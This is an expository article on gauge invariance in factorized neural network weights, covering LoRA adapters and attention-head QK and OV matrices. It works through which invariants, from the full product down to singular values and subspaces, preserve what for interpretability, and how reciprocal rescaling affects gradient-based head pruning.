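# Gauge-invariant quantities for interpreting factorized neural network weights

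## Factorized weights and why their factors are not unique

A neural network computes largely by multiplying vectors by matrices. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices, which are called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the weights and the vectors that pass through them to try to work out what computation a trained network performs. Often the network stores the matrix they want to study as two smaller matrices, called factors, and only the product of the factors acts on the rest of the network.

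Factorizing weights saves memory and arithmetic, but the factors are not unique. Infinitely many pairs of factors have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. A number computed from one factor may therefore reflect only the choice of pair, not what the network computes. Quantities that are the same for every such pair avoid this problem. They are called gauge-invariant, a term from physics.

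### A LoRA adapter

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a narrower task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap way of doing it, low-rank adaptation. Their method leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, exactly as it is and trains an update BA next to it. The factor B has size d × r and the factor A has size r × k. For an input vector x the layer then outputs

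h = W₀x + BAx.

In practice, a constant α/r multiplies the second term, but it only rescales the product and does not affect what follows. The inner dimension r is far smaller than d or k. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and BA can have rank at most r. Hu and colleagues expected a low rank to be enough because they hypothesized that the change a network needs for a new task has low rank. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, they found that an r of one or two could suffice. At r = 2, an update to a square matrix of that size has about 49,000 trained numbers, while the product has 151 million entries.

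Before deploying the network, one can add BA to W₀ and discard the factors. Hu and colleagues list this as an advantage because the merged network runs as fast as the original. The merged network also computes the same function as the unmerged one, even though it no longer contains B or A.

### An attention head

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. An attention head uses four weight matrices to move information from one token's residual stream to another's. W_Q, W_K and W_V have size d_head × d_model and map a residual-stream vector x to a query, a key and a value. W_O has size d_model × d_head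 and maps the head's result back to a residual-stream vector. The head dimension d_head is often 64 or 128, while d_model ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

To decide how far token i should attend to token j, the head takes the dot product of a query and a key:

q_iᵀk_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j.

A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights a_ij, which are positive and sum to one over j. The head then adds to the residual stream of token i the vector

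Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The right-hand sides no longer contain the queries, keys and values. They contain the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix W_O W_V, which determines what it writes. Each matrix is d_model × d_model and has rank at most d_head. In a passage that McCormick (2025) quotes, Elhage and colleagues describe the key, query and value vectors as "intermediate results in the computation of the low-rank matrices".

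In the smallest GPT-2 model, with d_model = 768 and d_head = 64, the two factors of a QK matrix contain 98,304 numbers, while their product contains 589,824. Elhage and colleagues point out that running the network with the products would be very wasteful. They expect the easiest form of a computation to understand and the fastest form to run to differ in general.

An OV matrix is a product BA with B = W_O and A = W_V. For a QK matrix, B = W_Qᵀ and A = W_K. The inner dimension is d_head in both cases, and its coordinates make up the head space. The results for adapters therefore also apply to heads, apart from one restriction on queries and keys described below.

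### Gauge transformations

Take any invertible r × r matrix G, and replace B by BG and A by G⁻¹A. Then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

Both factors have changed, but their product is the same. GL(r) is the group of all invertible r × r matrices, and O(r) is its subgroup of rotations and reflections. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) states that transforming a LoRA adapter's factors in this way with any G in GL(r) gives a functionally equivalent adapter.

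For the OV matrix, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the same rule: W_O becomes W_O G and W_V becomes G⁻¹W_V. The query factor is transposed in the query-key product, so W_Q becomes GᵀW_Q and W_K becomes G⁻¹W_K. This matches the rule in *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026), apart from how G is named. Rotary position encoding restricts which G can be used for queries and keys, and heads that share keys and values have to change together, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes.

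A gauge transformation is a change of factors that leaves the network's function unchanged. In physics, the word refers to redundancy in a description. For example, adding ten volts to the potential at every point of a circuit does not change any current. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, sets three requirements for a gauge transformation of a transformer. It must be possible to state the rule for changing the weights without knowing the weights, the change must be reversible, and the predicted probabilities must stay identical for every possible input. Vectors inside the model may change, and usually do. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) uses the word in the same sense for rotations of the query and key coordinates, which it treats as a redundancy of the parameters that does not constrain the function they compute.

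Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, proves both identities for attention and concludes that only the composition of the value and output maps is identifiable from what the head does. He adds that later components, such as layer normalization and the feed-forward layers, partly or completely break these invariances. That remark does not fit his proofs, because if changing the factors leaves the head's output unchanged for every input, the later layers receive the same input as before and produce the same output. However, the identities assume exact arithmetic. According to *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026), applying a general G to the value and output maps can change results slightly when the new factors are converted back to a low-precision number format.

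The group GL(r) has r² dimensions, so a pair of factors has r² redundant parameters. Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in the smallest GPT-2, about 1.3 percent of the model. Some 1.18 million of these come from the heads, and the rest come from rotating the whole residual stream. The small percentage understates how much the redundancy affects reading the weights, because one choice of G can change every entry of both factors at once.

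### A small example

Let B have the columns e₁ = (1,0,0) and e₂ = (0,1,0), and let A have the rows (3,0,0) and (0,1,0). The product BA is then the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1 and 0. It triples the first coordinate of an input, keeps the second and deletes the third. For the gauge transformation take

G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], with inverse G⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

To compare the two pairs one needs the singular value decomposition. Every matrix M of rank r is a sum

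M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

in which the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0 are strengths. M sends each v to its partner u, stretched by σ. For the product above the singular values are 3 and 1, and the singular directions are e₁ and e₂ on both sides.

| Quantity | (B, A) | (BG, G⁻¹A) |
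|---|---|---|
| Columns of the first factor | (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) |
| Cosine between these columns | 0 | 0.71 |
| Singular values of the first factor | 1, 1 | 1.62, 0.62 |
| Rows of the second factor | (3,0,0) and (0,1,0) | (3,−1,0) and (0,1,0) |
| Singular values of the second factor | 3, 1 | 3.18, 0.94 |
| Product | diag(3, 1, 0) | diag(3, 1, 0) |
| Singular values of the product | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
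| Column space of the first factor | plane of e₁ and e₂ | plane of e₁ and e₂ |

Interpreting the first pair component by component gives two separate channels, one from the first input coordinate to the first output coordinate and one from the second to the second. Interpreting the second pair the same way gives overlapping channels, because the second column now writes to both outputs and the first row subtracts part of the second input. The two extra contributions cancel in the sum, so the network's behavior provides no evidence for the second account over the first.

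The last line of the table concerns the column space of B, which is the set of all vectors Bz. The columns of BG are combinations of the columns of B, and because G is invertible, the columns of B are also combinations of the columns of BG. The two matrices therefore have the same column space. In the same way, A and G⁻¹A have the same row space. These factor subspaces limit what an adapter can do, since its output always lies in the column space of B and it maps any input perpendicular to the row space of A to zero.

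One can represent a subspace by its projector, the matrix that maps each vector to the nearest point of the subspace. For a B with independent columns the projector onto its column space is P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ. Putting BG in place of B gives

BG(GᵀBᵀBG)⁻¹GᵀBᵀ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ,

so P is the same whichever basis the factor supplies. In the example it is diag(1, 1, 0).

### The product is a complete invariant

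A function f of the factors is gauge-invariant if f(BG, G⁻¹A) = f(B, A) for every G in GL(r). The product BA is gauge-invariant. If the factors have full rank, meaning that the r columns of B are linearly independent and so are the r rows of A, then no gauge-invariant function gives more information about the factors than BA does.

*Claim.* Two full-rank pairs (B, A) and (B′, A′) have the same product exactly when B′ = BG and A′ = G⁻¹A for some G in GL(r).

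*Proof.* If such a G exists, the products agree by the calculation above. Suppose conversely that BA = B′A′.

1. Because A has independent rows, the matrix R = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ exists and satisfies AR = I.
2. Multiplying BA = B′A′ by R on the right gives B = B′H, where H = A′R is an r × r matrix.
3. B has rank r, and B′H cannot have a higher rank than H. So H has rank r and is invertible. Put G = H⁻¹, which gives B′ = BG.
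4. Now BA = B′A′ = BGA′, and therefore B(A − GA′) = 0. Since B has independent columns it sends only the zero vector to zero, so A = GA′, which is to say A′ = G⁻¹A. ∎

Let f be any gauge-invariant function of the factors. Any two full-rank pairs with the same product are related by some G, so f has the same value on both. f therefore depends only on BA, which is called a complete invariant. This means that any invariant statistic of the factors can be computed from the product alone. For example, the column space of B equals the column space of BA.

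Other invariants are incomplete. For example, diag(3, 1, 0) and diag(1, 3, 0) have the same nonzero singular values, 3 and 1, but act differently on inputs. Putterman and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks that take adapters as input. A network that receives the entries of the product can approximate any continuous invariant function on a compact set of full-rank matrices, but one that receives only the singular values cannot.

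The full-rank condition matters because it does not always hold. Hu and colleagues start training with B = 0, when many unrelated choices of A give the same product, zero. A trained adapter can also have rank below r.

For attention heads, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the QK and OV products, rather than their factors, as the canonical representation of each head. It studies how to connect and combine separately trained networks, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out the same invertible symmetries for the same purpose. Combining networks factor by factor can fail badly because the factors are not unique. For example, the pairs (B, A) and (−B, −A) define the same adapter, but averaging them factor by factor gives zero.

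### What one hopes to read from the factors

The proof covers only the function that the factors compute. Two pairs with the same product can come from different training runs, and they can behave differently if training continues. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows this for the simplest gauge transformation, which multiplies a head's query weights by a positive number c and divides its key weights by c. The attention scores stay the same, but the gradients of the two factors scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change. A factor may therefore contain information about training that the product lacks, though whether a given factor does is an empirical question.

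How much the ambiguity matters depends on what one wants to know. People examine factors to find a meaning for each column of B or a pairing between the i-th row of A and the i-th column of B. They also want to measure how strong a component is, or to tell whether two adapters write in the same directions. In the example, the pairing and the angle between the columns depend on the choice of factors, but the plane into which the adapter writes does not. The product BA is invariant and fully determines the function, though in a large model it has many millions of entries and is hard to interpret. Singular values, singular directions and subspaces are far more compact, but each discards some information. How much of what people hope to learn from factors can they learn from invariants alone?

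## Finding which changes leave a layer's function unchanged

In a LoRA adapter, B and A are multiplied directly, so any invertible G cancels against G⁻¹. In other layers, a rotation, a normalization or a nonlinear function may sit between two weight matrices, and G cancels only if it can pass through that operation. Interpreting a factorized layer should therefore begin with writing out its formula, working out which changes cancel, and checking the answer on the actual network.

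The changes that cancel form the layer's gauge group. Its dimension is the number of redundant parameters.

| Weights | Changes that preserve the function | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | any G in GL(r) | r² |
| OV factors of a head | any G in GL(d_head) | d_head² |
| QK factors, no rotary encoding | any G in GL(d_head) | d_head² |
| QK factors, rotary encoding | one rotation and one scaling per frequency plane | d_head |
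| QK factors, normalized queries and keys, no rotary encoding or gains | one shared element of O(d_head), two separate scalings | d_head(d_head − 1)/2 + 2 |
| Gated layer with d_ff channels | one scaling per channel, any reordering of channels | d_ff |

### Standard attention and its biases

The G for a head's QK factors can be chosen independently of the G for its OV factors. A layer sums its heads' outputs, so reordering the heads also preserves the layer's function.

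Many models add bias vectors b_Q, b_K and b_V to the queries, keys and values. These vectors lie in head space and must change with the weights. *Architecture Before the Formula* gives the rule for queries and keys, which in the notation used here turns b_Q into Gᵀb_Q and b_K into G⁻¹b_K. Similarly, b_V becomes G⁻¹b_V.

Biases also bring redundancy of their own. Without rotary encoding, the score of token i for token j is

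(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K x_j + b_K) = (W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀW_K x_j + (W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀb_K.

The last term is the same for every j, and adding the same number to all of softmax's inputs does not change its output, so the key bias has no effect. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves that some biases in softmax attention have no effect and regards this as mostly a curiosity. It matters more when interpreting weights, because a large key bias in such a model means nothing. The value bias does have an effect, but since the attention weights sum to one, it only adds the constant W_O b_V to the output. One can move that constant into the output bias.

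### Rotary position encoding

Models such as LLaMA and Qwen tell the head where each token is by rotating its queries and keys. Rotary position encoding splits the head space into d_head/2 planes. At position t it rotates plane a by the angle tθ_a, where θ_a is the plane's frequency. Let R(t) be the matrix that does this in all planes at once. Because R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j − i), the score depends only on the offset τ = j − i:

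x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K x_j.

Replacing W_Q by GᵀW_Q and W_K by G⁻¹W_K changes the R(τ) in the middle of the attention score to G R(τ) G⁻¹. If the factors have full rank, the score stays the same for all inputs exactly when G commutes with the rotation R(τ) for every τ.

To find the matrices that do, divide G into 2 × 2 blocks G_ab, where G_ab maps plane b to plane a. Write ρ(θ) for the rotation of a plane by θ. At τ = 1 the condition becomes

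G_ab ρ(θ_b) = ρ(θ_a) G_ab.

1. Take two different planes, and suppose that G_ab is not zero. If G_ab sends a vector v to zero, the equation implies that it also sends ρ(θ_b)v to zero. In the usual design all frequencies are different and lie between 0 and 1 radian per token, so ρ(θ_b) maps no line to itself. G_ab therefore sends only the zero vector to zero and has an inverse. Then ρ(θ_a) = G_ab ρ(θ_b) G_ab⁻¹, and the two rotations have the same trace, so cos θ_a = cos θ_b. This is impossible for two different angles in that range. Hence G_ab = 0, and G cannot mix planes.
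2. Within one plane, G_aa must commute with a rotation by an angle that is not a multiple of π. Comparing entries shows that G_aa has the form [[p, −q], [q, p]], which is a rotation times a scaling. Every such matrix commutes with all rotations of the plane, so the condition then holds at every τ. ∎

This leaves two free numbers per plane, or d_head in total. For a head of dimension 128, the QK freedom falls from 16,384 dimensions to 128. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) derive the same group in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* and note that it grows if some frequencies coincide. The OV factors keep all of GL(d_head) because the rotations don't act on the values.

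Because the group is smaller in a rotary model, the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K no longer determines where the head attends. That requires the whole family of invariants W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, with one matrix for each offset τ, because a general G leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged but changes the scores at nonzero offsets.

### Shared keys, normalized queries and gated layers

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. A change to the shared key matrix must cancel in every query head of the group, so those heads must all use the same G. The same holds for the value and output matrices. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 shared key-value heads of dimension 128 has 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 redundant OV dimensions, compared with 524,288 for 32 separate heads. With rotary encoding, the layer has another 8 × 128 = 1,024 for queries and keys.

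Some models divide each query and each key by its length before taking the dot product. G is compatible with this normalization only if it multiplies the length of every vector by the same factor, so it must be a number c times an element O of O(d_head). W_Q can then become cOW_Q while W_K becomes c′OW_K. The numbers c and c′ need not be reciprocals, because each normalization removes its own factor. This change multiplies the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K by cc′ without affecting the network, so the matrix's overall size is not meaningful in such a head. Often a learned gain then multiplies each normalized coordinate. If the products of query gain and key gain differ between coordinates, only reorderings and sign changes remain from O(d_head), and the gains must be reordered to match. Scaling a query gain up and the matching key gain down by the same factor also leaves the function unchanged. Normalization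 layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the scalings by c and c′ slightly inexact. *Same Function, Different Gradients* excludes normalization from its tests partly for this reason.

A gated feed-forward layer of the SwiGLU type computes

W_d [SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth curve applied to each entry. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, give two reasons why a rotation cannot pass through this formula into W_g and W_u. Applying SiLU to a rotated vector differs from rotating the result, and so does multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry. One can still multiply row j of W_u by a nonzero number and divide column j of W_d by it, or reorder the channels in all three matrices together. Without SiLU one can rescale the rows of W_g as well, and the layer becomes a product of three factors with invariants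 of its own.

Each hidden channel of a gated layer therefore remains identifiable, although its position in the list and the scale of two of its weight vectors can change. In a head's value space, a general G mixes each coordinate with all the others, so individual coordinates are not identifiable.

### Testing the group numerically

It is easy to forget a bias or transpose the wrong matrix, so the derivation should be checked by drawing a random element of the group, changing all the weights and biases it affects, and running the original and changed networks on the same inputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* provides code for this. The code records the largest difference between the two networks' raw outputs and the share of predictions that change. By default, it stops if the difference exceeds 0.01 or if more than 0.1 percent of predictions change. Random dropout must be off, and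 the study also turned off a fast, low-precision mode of matrix multiplication. None of its classifiers changed any labels. Among its language models, predictions changed only under a query-key scaling in GPT-2-large, where rounding changed 0.0492 percent of next-token predictions.

The random element should be far from the identity, or an invalid change may pass because its effect is small. It should also be well conditioned, meaning it does not stretch some directions far more than others, since that would magnify rounding errors. The inputs need several tokens, because with only one the attention weight is always 1 and any change to the queries and keys passes.

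It helps to include a change that should fail, such as a general G applied to the queries and keys of a rotary model. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, tested valid and invalid transformations on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The valid ones preserved the outputs to machine precision, and the invalid ones produced large errors. They take this as support for their claim that the group contains no other transformations. The support is limited, because testing some invalid changes cannot rule out an untested valid one.

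### Proofs that nothing is missing

Only a proof can rule that out. Wang and Wang prove that for standard attention with h heads, the gauge group consists of exactly h copies of GL(d_head) for the queries and keys, h copies for the values and outputs, and the reorderings of the heads. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that inputs can control each head's attention well enough. They show that two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the QK and OV changes are independent. For rotary encoding, they obtain the smaller group derived above.

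Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, reach the same groups for both cases. Their main step is to show that if a layer's heads all have different, nonzero scoring rules and the layer's output is zero for every input, then all its OV matrices are zero. They prove this by multiplying out the softmax denominators and studying the resulting sum of exponentials.

If two standard attention layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Any two heads in this larger layer with the same QK matrix can be merged by adding their OV matrices. Once all such heads are merged, every OV matrix must be zero. Since no full-rank head has a zero OV matrix, every head in one original layer must have a partner in the other with the same QK and OV matrices. Because these products are equal, the partners' factors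 are related by some G, as the previous section proved.

The argument requires that no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix. Two heads with the same QK matrix attend identically, and only the sum of their OV matrices matters, so moving part of the output from one head to the other leaves the layer's function unchanged. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also proves that attention with generic weights has no hidden symmetries.

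One can now count the redundant parameters. In Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, the authors note that the group acts freely on generic weights, which means that no element except the identity leaves the weights as they are. Each dimension of the group therefore accounts for one redundant parameter. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and d_head = 64 has

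12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

of them, in agreement with the figure of over 1.1 million that Wang and Wang give for a model of 110 million parameters. As a share of the attention weights this is 1/(2h) when h × d_head = d_model, as Morrow shows, or about 4 percent for 12 heads. A single head of full width would waste half its weights.

These proofs settle the question for one attention layer that may receive any input, but it is still open for whole networks. Wang and Wang state that the gauge group of a full model is the product of its layers' groups, but this leaves out changes that span several layers, such as the rotation of the whole residual stream that van Nierop counts. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description for deep models. A layer inside a network also never receives arbitrary inputs. For example, if a normalization makes the entries of every input sum to zero, adding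 the same number to all entries in a row of W_K has no effect, although it changes the QK matrix.

### Claims that are not about the function

The gauge group can be used to test whether a claim about a layer is about its function. Yao and colleagues develop such a test for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal spaces. They require anyone making a claim to name a group of changes that count only as changes in description. This group must include every function-preserving change that the architecture allows, and it may include others. No change in the group may alter whether the claim is true.

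Almost by definition, a statement cannot be about a function if it is true of one set of weights that computes the function and false of another. It is harder to identify the relevant group, because it depends on where one reads the vectors. Changing a head's factors does not change the residual stream, so this test does not exclude angles measured there. In head space without rotary encoding, it excludes all angles. If some inner product b of two keys were invariant, scaling all keys by c would leave it unchanged. But b(cv, cw) = c²b(v, w), which equals b(v, w) for every c only if b is zero. The dot product of a query with a key does not change, because the query shrinks when the key grows.

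Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method for saving memory when a language model processes long texts. A model stores the keys of earlier tokens in a cache, and KeyDiff decides which to discard by the cosine similarity between them. In a rotary model, one can scale each frequency plane of the keys separately and scale the queries the opposite way. Take a head space with two planes and the keys

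k₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and k₂ = (1, 0, −1, 0).

Their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first plane by 3 raises it to 0.8, and multiplying the second plane by 3 instead lowers it to −0.8. The attention scores are the same in all three cases, yet KeyDiff could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, which depends on how the weights are written. They do not dispute that the method works well in practice.

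They also derive a measure that does not depend on it. Let Ω be the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur. The squared distance between two keys is then

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

which is the average squared change in score when one key replaces the other. A gauge transformation changes Ω and the keys in opposite ways, so d stays the same. It does depend on which queries occur, and so on the text as well as the network. Yao and colleagues give no experiment on whether it would choose better tokens to discard.

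The cosine stays invariant if only rotations are allowed. Bento and Seabra justify this restriction by pointing to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that training usually includes. Rotations preserve the penalty, while general matrices in GL(d_head) do not. But the function the trained layer computes does not include weight decay. Yao and colleagues reject the restriction whenever the architecture allows more than rotations, though they grant that the trained weights are a fact in their own right.

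### Rankings based on gradients

Some methods rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and remove those with the smallest. The reciprocal scaling described earlier can change such rankings, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* measures by how much. Let a and b be the squared gradient lengths for the two factors of a head. A scaling by c turns the head's squared score into

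ac² + b/c².

This score has a minimum of 2√(ab) and no maximum. Each head has its own c, so if neither gradient is zero for any head, one can produce any ranking of the heads by raising their scores one at a time.

The study then rescaled trained models and compared rankings before and after. In 66 tests on attention layers of text classifiers, the median overlap between the two lists of top three heads was one third. The most extreme case was an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The study removed 22 of its heads by gradient ranking, and the lists from the original and rescaled weights differed in four heads. After pruning, the model reached 50.92 percent accuracy with the list from the original weights, which is close to chance, and 94.84 percent with the list from the rescaled weights, which suggests that the weights as stored don't necessarily give the better ranking.

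Large artificial scalings may exaggerate the problem for ordinary models. In the eight public models the study examined, scalings between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to make the paired factors equal in size. In 324 tests on a DistilBERT classifier, mild scalings left an average overlap of 0.787, compared with 0.512 for strong ones. But even mild scalings sometimes had large effects. In one paraphrase task, they changed the accuracy after pruning by almost 18 percentage points. In practice, some methods for storing weights at low precision rescale or rotate them first to reduce rounding errors without changing the exact function.

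For LoRA adapters, the choice of factors affects which component looks expendable. Deleting one column of B and the matching row of A changes the product BA by an amount that depends on G. According to the study, the size of this change can be any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of BA.

Some scores avoid the problem. Removing each head in turn and measuring the effect gave the same top three in all 66 tests, and so did making the paired factors equal in size before computing gradients. Agreement does not make a ranking good, and the study notes that pruning by a stable list can still harm accuracy. For low-rank products it also gives a score that no G in GL(r) can change. With Z for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA, and P_B and P_A for the projectors onto the column space of B and the row space of A, the score is the length of

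P_B Z + Z P_A − P_B Z P_A.

This is the part of the gradient that, to first order, changes BA without raising its rank. The score is a single number for the whole adapter, with no separate values for its r components.

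## What the product, the singular values and the subspaces each keep

Every function of the product BA is gauge-invariant, so there are many invariants. They differ in how much of the product they determine. The table lists the common ones from complete to coarse, with the number of independent numbers in each for an attention head of the smallest GPT-2, where r = 64 and d = 768.

| Invariant | Independent numbers | What it leaves open |
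|---|---|---|
| Product BA | 94,208 | nothing about the function |
| Singular values, column space and row space | 90,176 | which input direction goes to which output direction |
| Column space and row space | 90,112 | the pairing and all strengths |
| Singular values | 64 | all directions |
| Norm or effective rank | 1 | all directions and most of the strengths |

The product determines every invariant ranked below it, including the subspaces and the singular values. Those two do not determine each other, and the subspaces rank higher only because they take more numbers to describe. Coarser invariants are easier to inspect, so it makes sense to use the coarsest one that still answers the question.

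### Where the counts come from

The two factors contain 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 numbers. Subtracting the 64² = 4,096 dimensions of the gauge group GL(64) leaves 94,208 free parameters. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives a formula that produces the same count without using the factors. The m × d matrices of rank k form a smooth set of dimension k(m + d − k), which here is 64 × 1,472 = 94,208. The product has 589,824 entries, but its low rank limits it to 16 percent as many free parameters.

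To divide up the 94,208, choose a matrix U₀ whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the column space, and a matrix V₀ that does the same for the row space. Then

BA = U₀ K V₀ᵀ

for some invertible 64 × 64 matrix K.

1. Near a given r-dimensional subspace, one can describe any other by a linear map from the given subspace to the d − r directions perpendicular to it. Choosing a subspace therefore takes r(d − r) = 64 × 704 = 45,056 numbers, and choosing both takes 90,112.
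2. The remaining 4,096 numbers are the entries of K. Its singular value decomposition is K = XΣYᵀ, where Σ contains the 64 singular values of BA.
3. X and Y are elements of O(64), which has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 dimensions. Together they account for the last 4,032 numbers. They set how the singular directions lie within the two subspaces and which input direction goes with which output direction.

At low rank, almost all the numbers needed to specify the product describe its subspaces. For a rank-2 adapter on a square GPT-3 matrix with d = 12,288, the subspaces account for 49,144 of the 49,148 numbers, and the other four are two singular values and two angles. These four still matter a great deal, because a count of dimensions does not measure how much each one affects the network's behavior.

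### The product

Only the product shows whether two sets of factors compute the same thing. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes optimizing over the product as the most direct way to avoid the gauge symmetry during training. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) uses the query-key products to measure how much the heads of a model differ, and *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) compares adapters by their products.

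A common similarity measure for two matrices M and M′ is tr(MᵀM′), the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For adapters, one can compute it without forming the large matrices:

tr((BA)ᵀB′A′) = tr((BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ)).

Both brackets on the right are r × r when both adapters have rank r. Dividing by the norms of the two products gives a cosine that does not depend on the choice of factors.

An adapter's product depends on the coordinates of the layer it modifies. Suppose BA is added to a head's query matrix W_Q. Rotating the head's queries and keys by R turns W_Q + BA into RW_Q + RBA, so the same adapter now has the product RBA. This causes no trouble within one frozen network, because its coordinates stay fixed. But separately trained networks can have unrelated head coordinates, and *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* derives conditions under which their adapters for the same task are nearly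 orthogonal. A low cosine between adapters from two networks is therefore weak evidence that the adapters do different things. Comparing the change in the QK matrix, AᵀBᵀW_K, removes the dependence on head coordinates, but the coordinates of the two residual streams may still differ.

### Singular values with both subspaces

The full singular value decomposition loses nothing, because adding up the terms σuvᵀ gives back the product. Information disappears when one replaces the singular directions by the subspaces they span. Consider

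M₁ = 3e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ and M₂ = 3e₁e₂ᵀ + e₂e₁ᵀ.

M₁ and M₂ both have singular values 3 and 1, and their column and row spaces are all the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂. But M₁ sends e₁ to 3e₁ and e₂ to e₂, while M₂ sends e₁ to e₂ and e₂ to 3e₁, so their outputs for the input e₁ are perpendicular. The similarity tr(M₁ᵀM₂) is 0, the same as for two adapters with no subspace in common.

Suppose that e₁ is the direction for "this text is French" and e₂ is the direction for "this text is a question". M₁ amplifies the French signal and passes the question signal on. M₂ writes a strong French signal whenever the text is a question. An analyst who has only the singular values and the subspaces cannot tell M₁ from M₂.

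The two matrices belong to a family that shares the same singular values and subspaces. The family consists of every matrix whose upper-left block is X diag(3, 1) Yᵀ, with X and Y in O(2), and whose other entries are zero. X and Y each contribute one free angle, which gives the two angles counted above for rank 2. The family also includes −M₁, which maps every input to the negative of M₁'s output.

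If the inputs and outputs lie in the same space, as they do for an OV matrix, the trace of the product is also gauge-invariant. It differs between the two matrices, with a value of 4 for M₁ and 0 for M₂. A single number can therefore contain information that the singular values and subspaces together lack, which is why the bottom row of the table mentions only the norm and effective rank.

### The subspaces alone

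Some questions are only about what a layer could do, such as whether an adapter can write in a given direction at all. We can answer these from the subspaces, without K.

A subspace does not record how strongly a head uses each direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats this as an advantage when comparing heads. It criticizes the composition score, an older measure of how well one head's output matches another head's input, for weighting each overlap by the singular values. A few strong directions can then dominate the score, whereas subspace overlap counts all directions equally. This suits a search for shared structure but is a poor guide to how much one head affects another, because a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one.

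Weak directions also make subspaces unstable. Compare

3e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.001e₂e₂ᵀ with 3e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.001e₃e₃ᵀ.

The two matrices differ by 0.0014 in norm, so they act almost identically, but their column spaces share only e₁, and the remaining directions are perpendicular. If the 0.001 came from rounding or the last few training steps, the difference between the subspaces is meaningless. The singular values show when this is a risk, so it is sensible to report them with any comparison of subspaces.

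### The singular values alone

The singular values describe how strongly the layer acts and how many directions its effect spreads across. They don't specify those directions, so they can't be used to determine which inputs matter or what the layer writes.

Experiments by Putterman and colleagues offer a way to measure the effect of this loss. They fine-tuned thousands of models with LoRA, then trained other networks to predict facts about each model from its adapters. Two of these networks received gauge-invariant inputs, one taking only the singular values of the products and the other taking all of the products' entries.

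| What the network had to predict | From singular values | From the product |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes of the celebrity in the training photos | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| Which of ten image classes were in the training data | 65.6% | 88.9% |
| How many of those classes there were | 73.1% | 31.6% |
| Which of 19 text sources were in the training data | 55.1% | 62.5% |
| Loss on validation data (share of variance explained) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

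The first three rows concern image generators based on Stable Diffusion, and the last two concern a Qwen2 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The product was better for identifying what the training data contained. The singular values did as well or better at predicting quantities such as the number of classes or the loss.

In the third row, the network predicted the number of classes better from the singular values than from the product. The product contains at least as much information about the number of classes, because one can compute the singular values from it. But it has far more entries, and the network had only about 2,000 adapters to learn from. When given the product, the network did not fit even its training examples well on this task. A complete invariant is guaranteed to contain the answer, but a person or a network may still fail to find it. Discarding the directions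 can help if the relevant information lies in the strengths.

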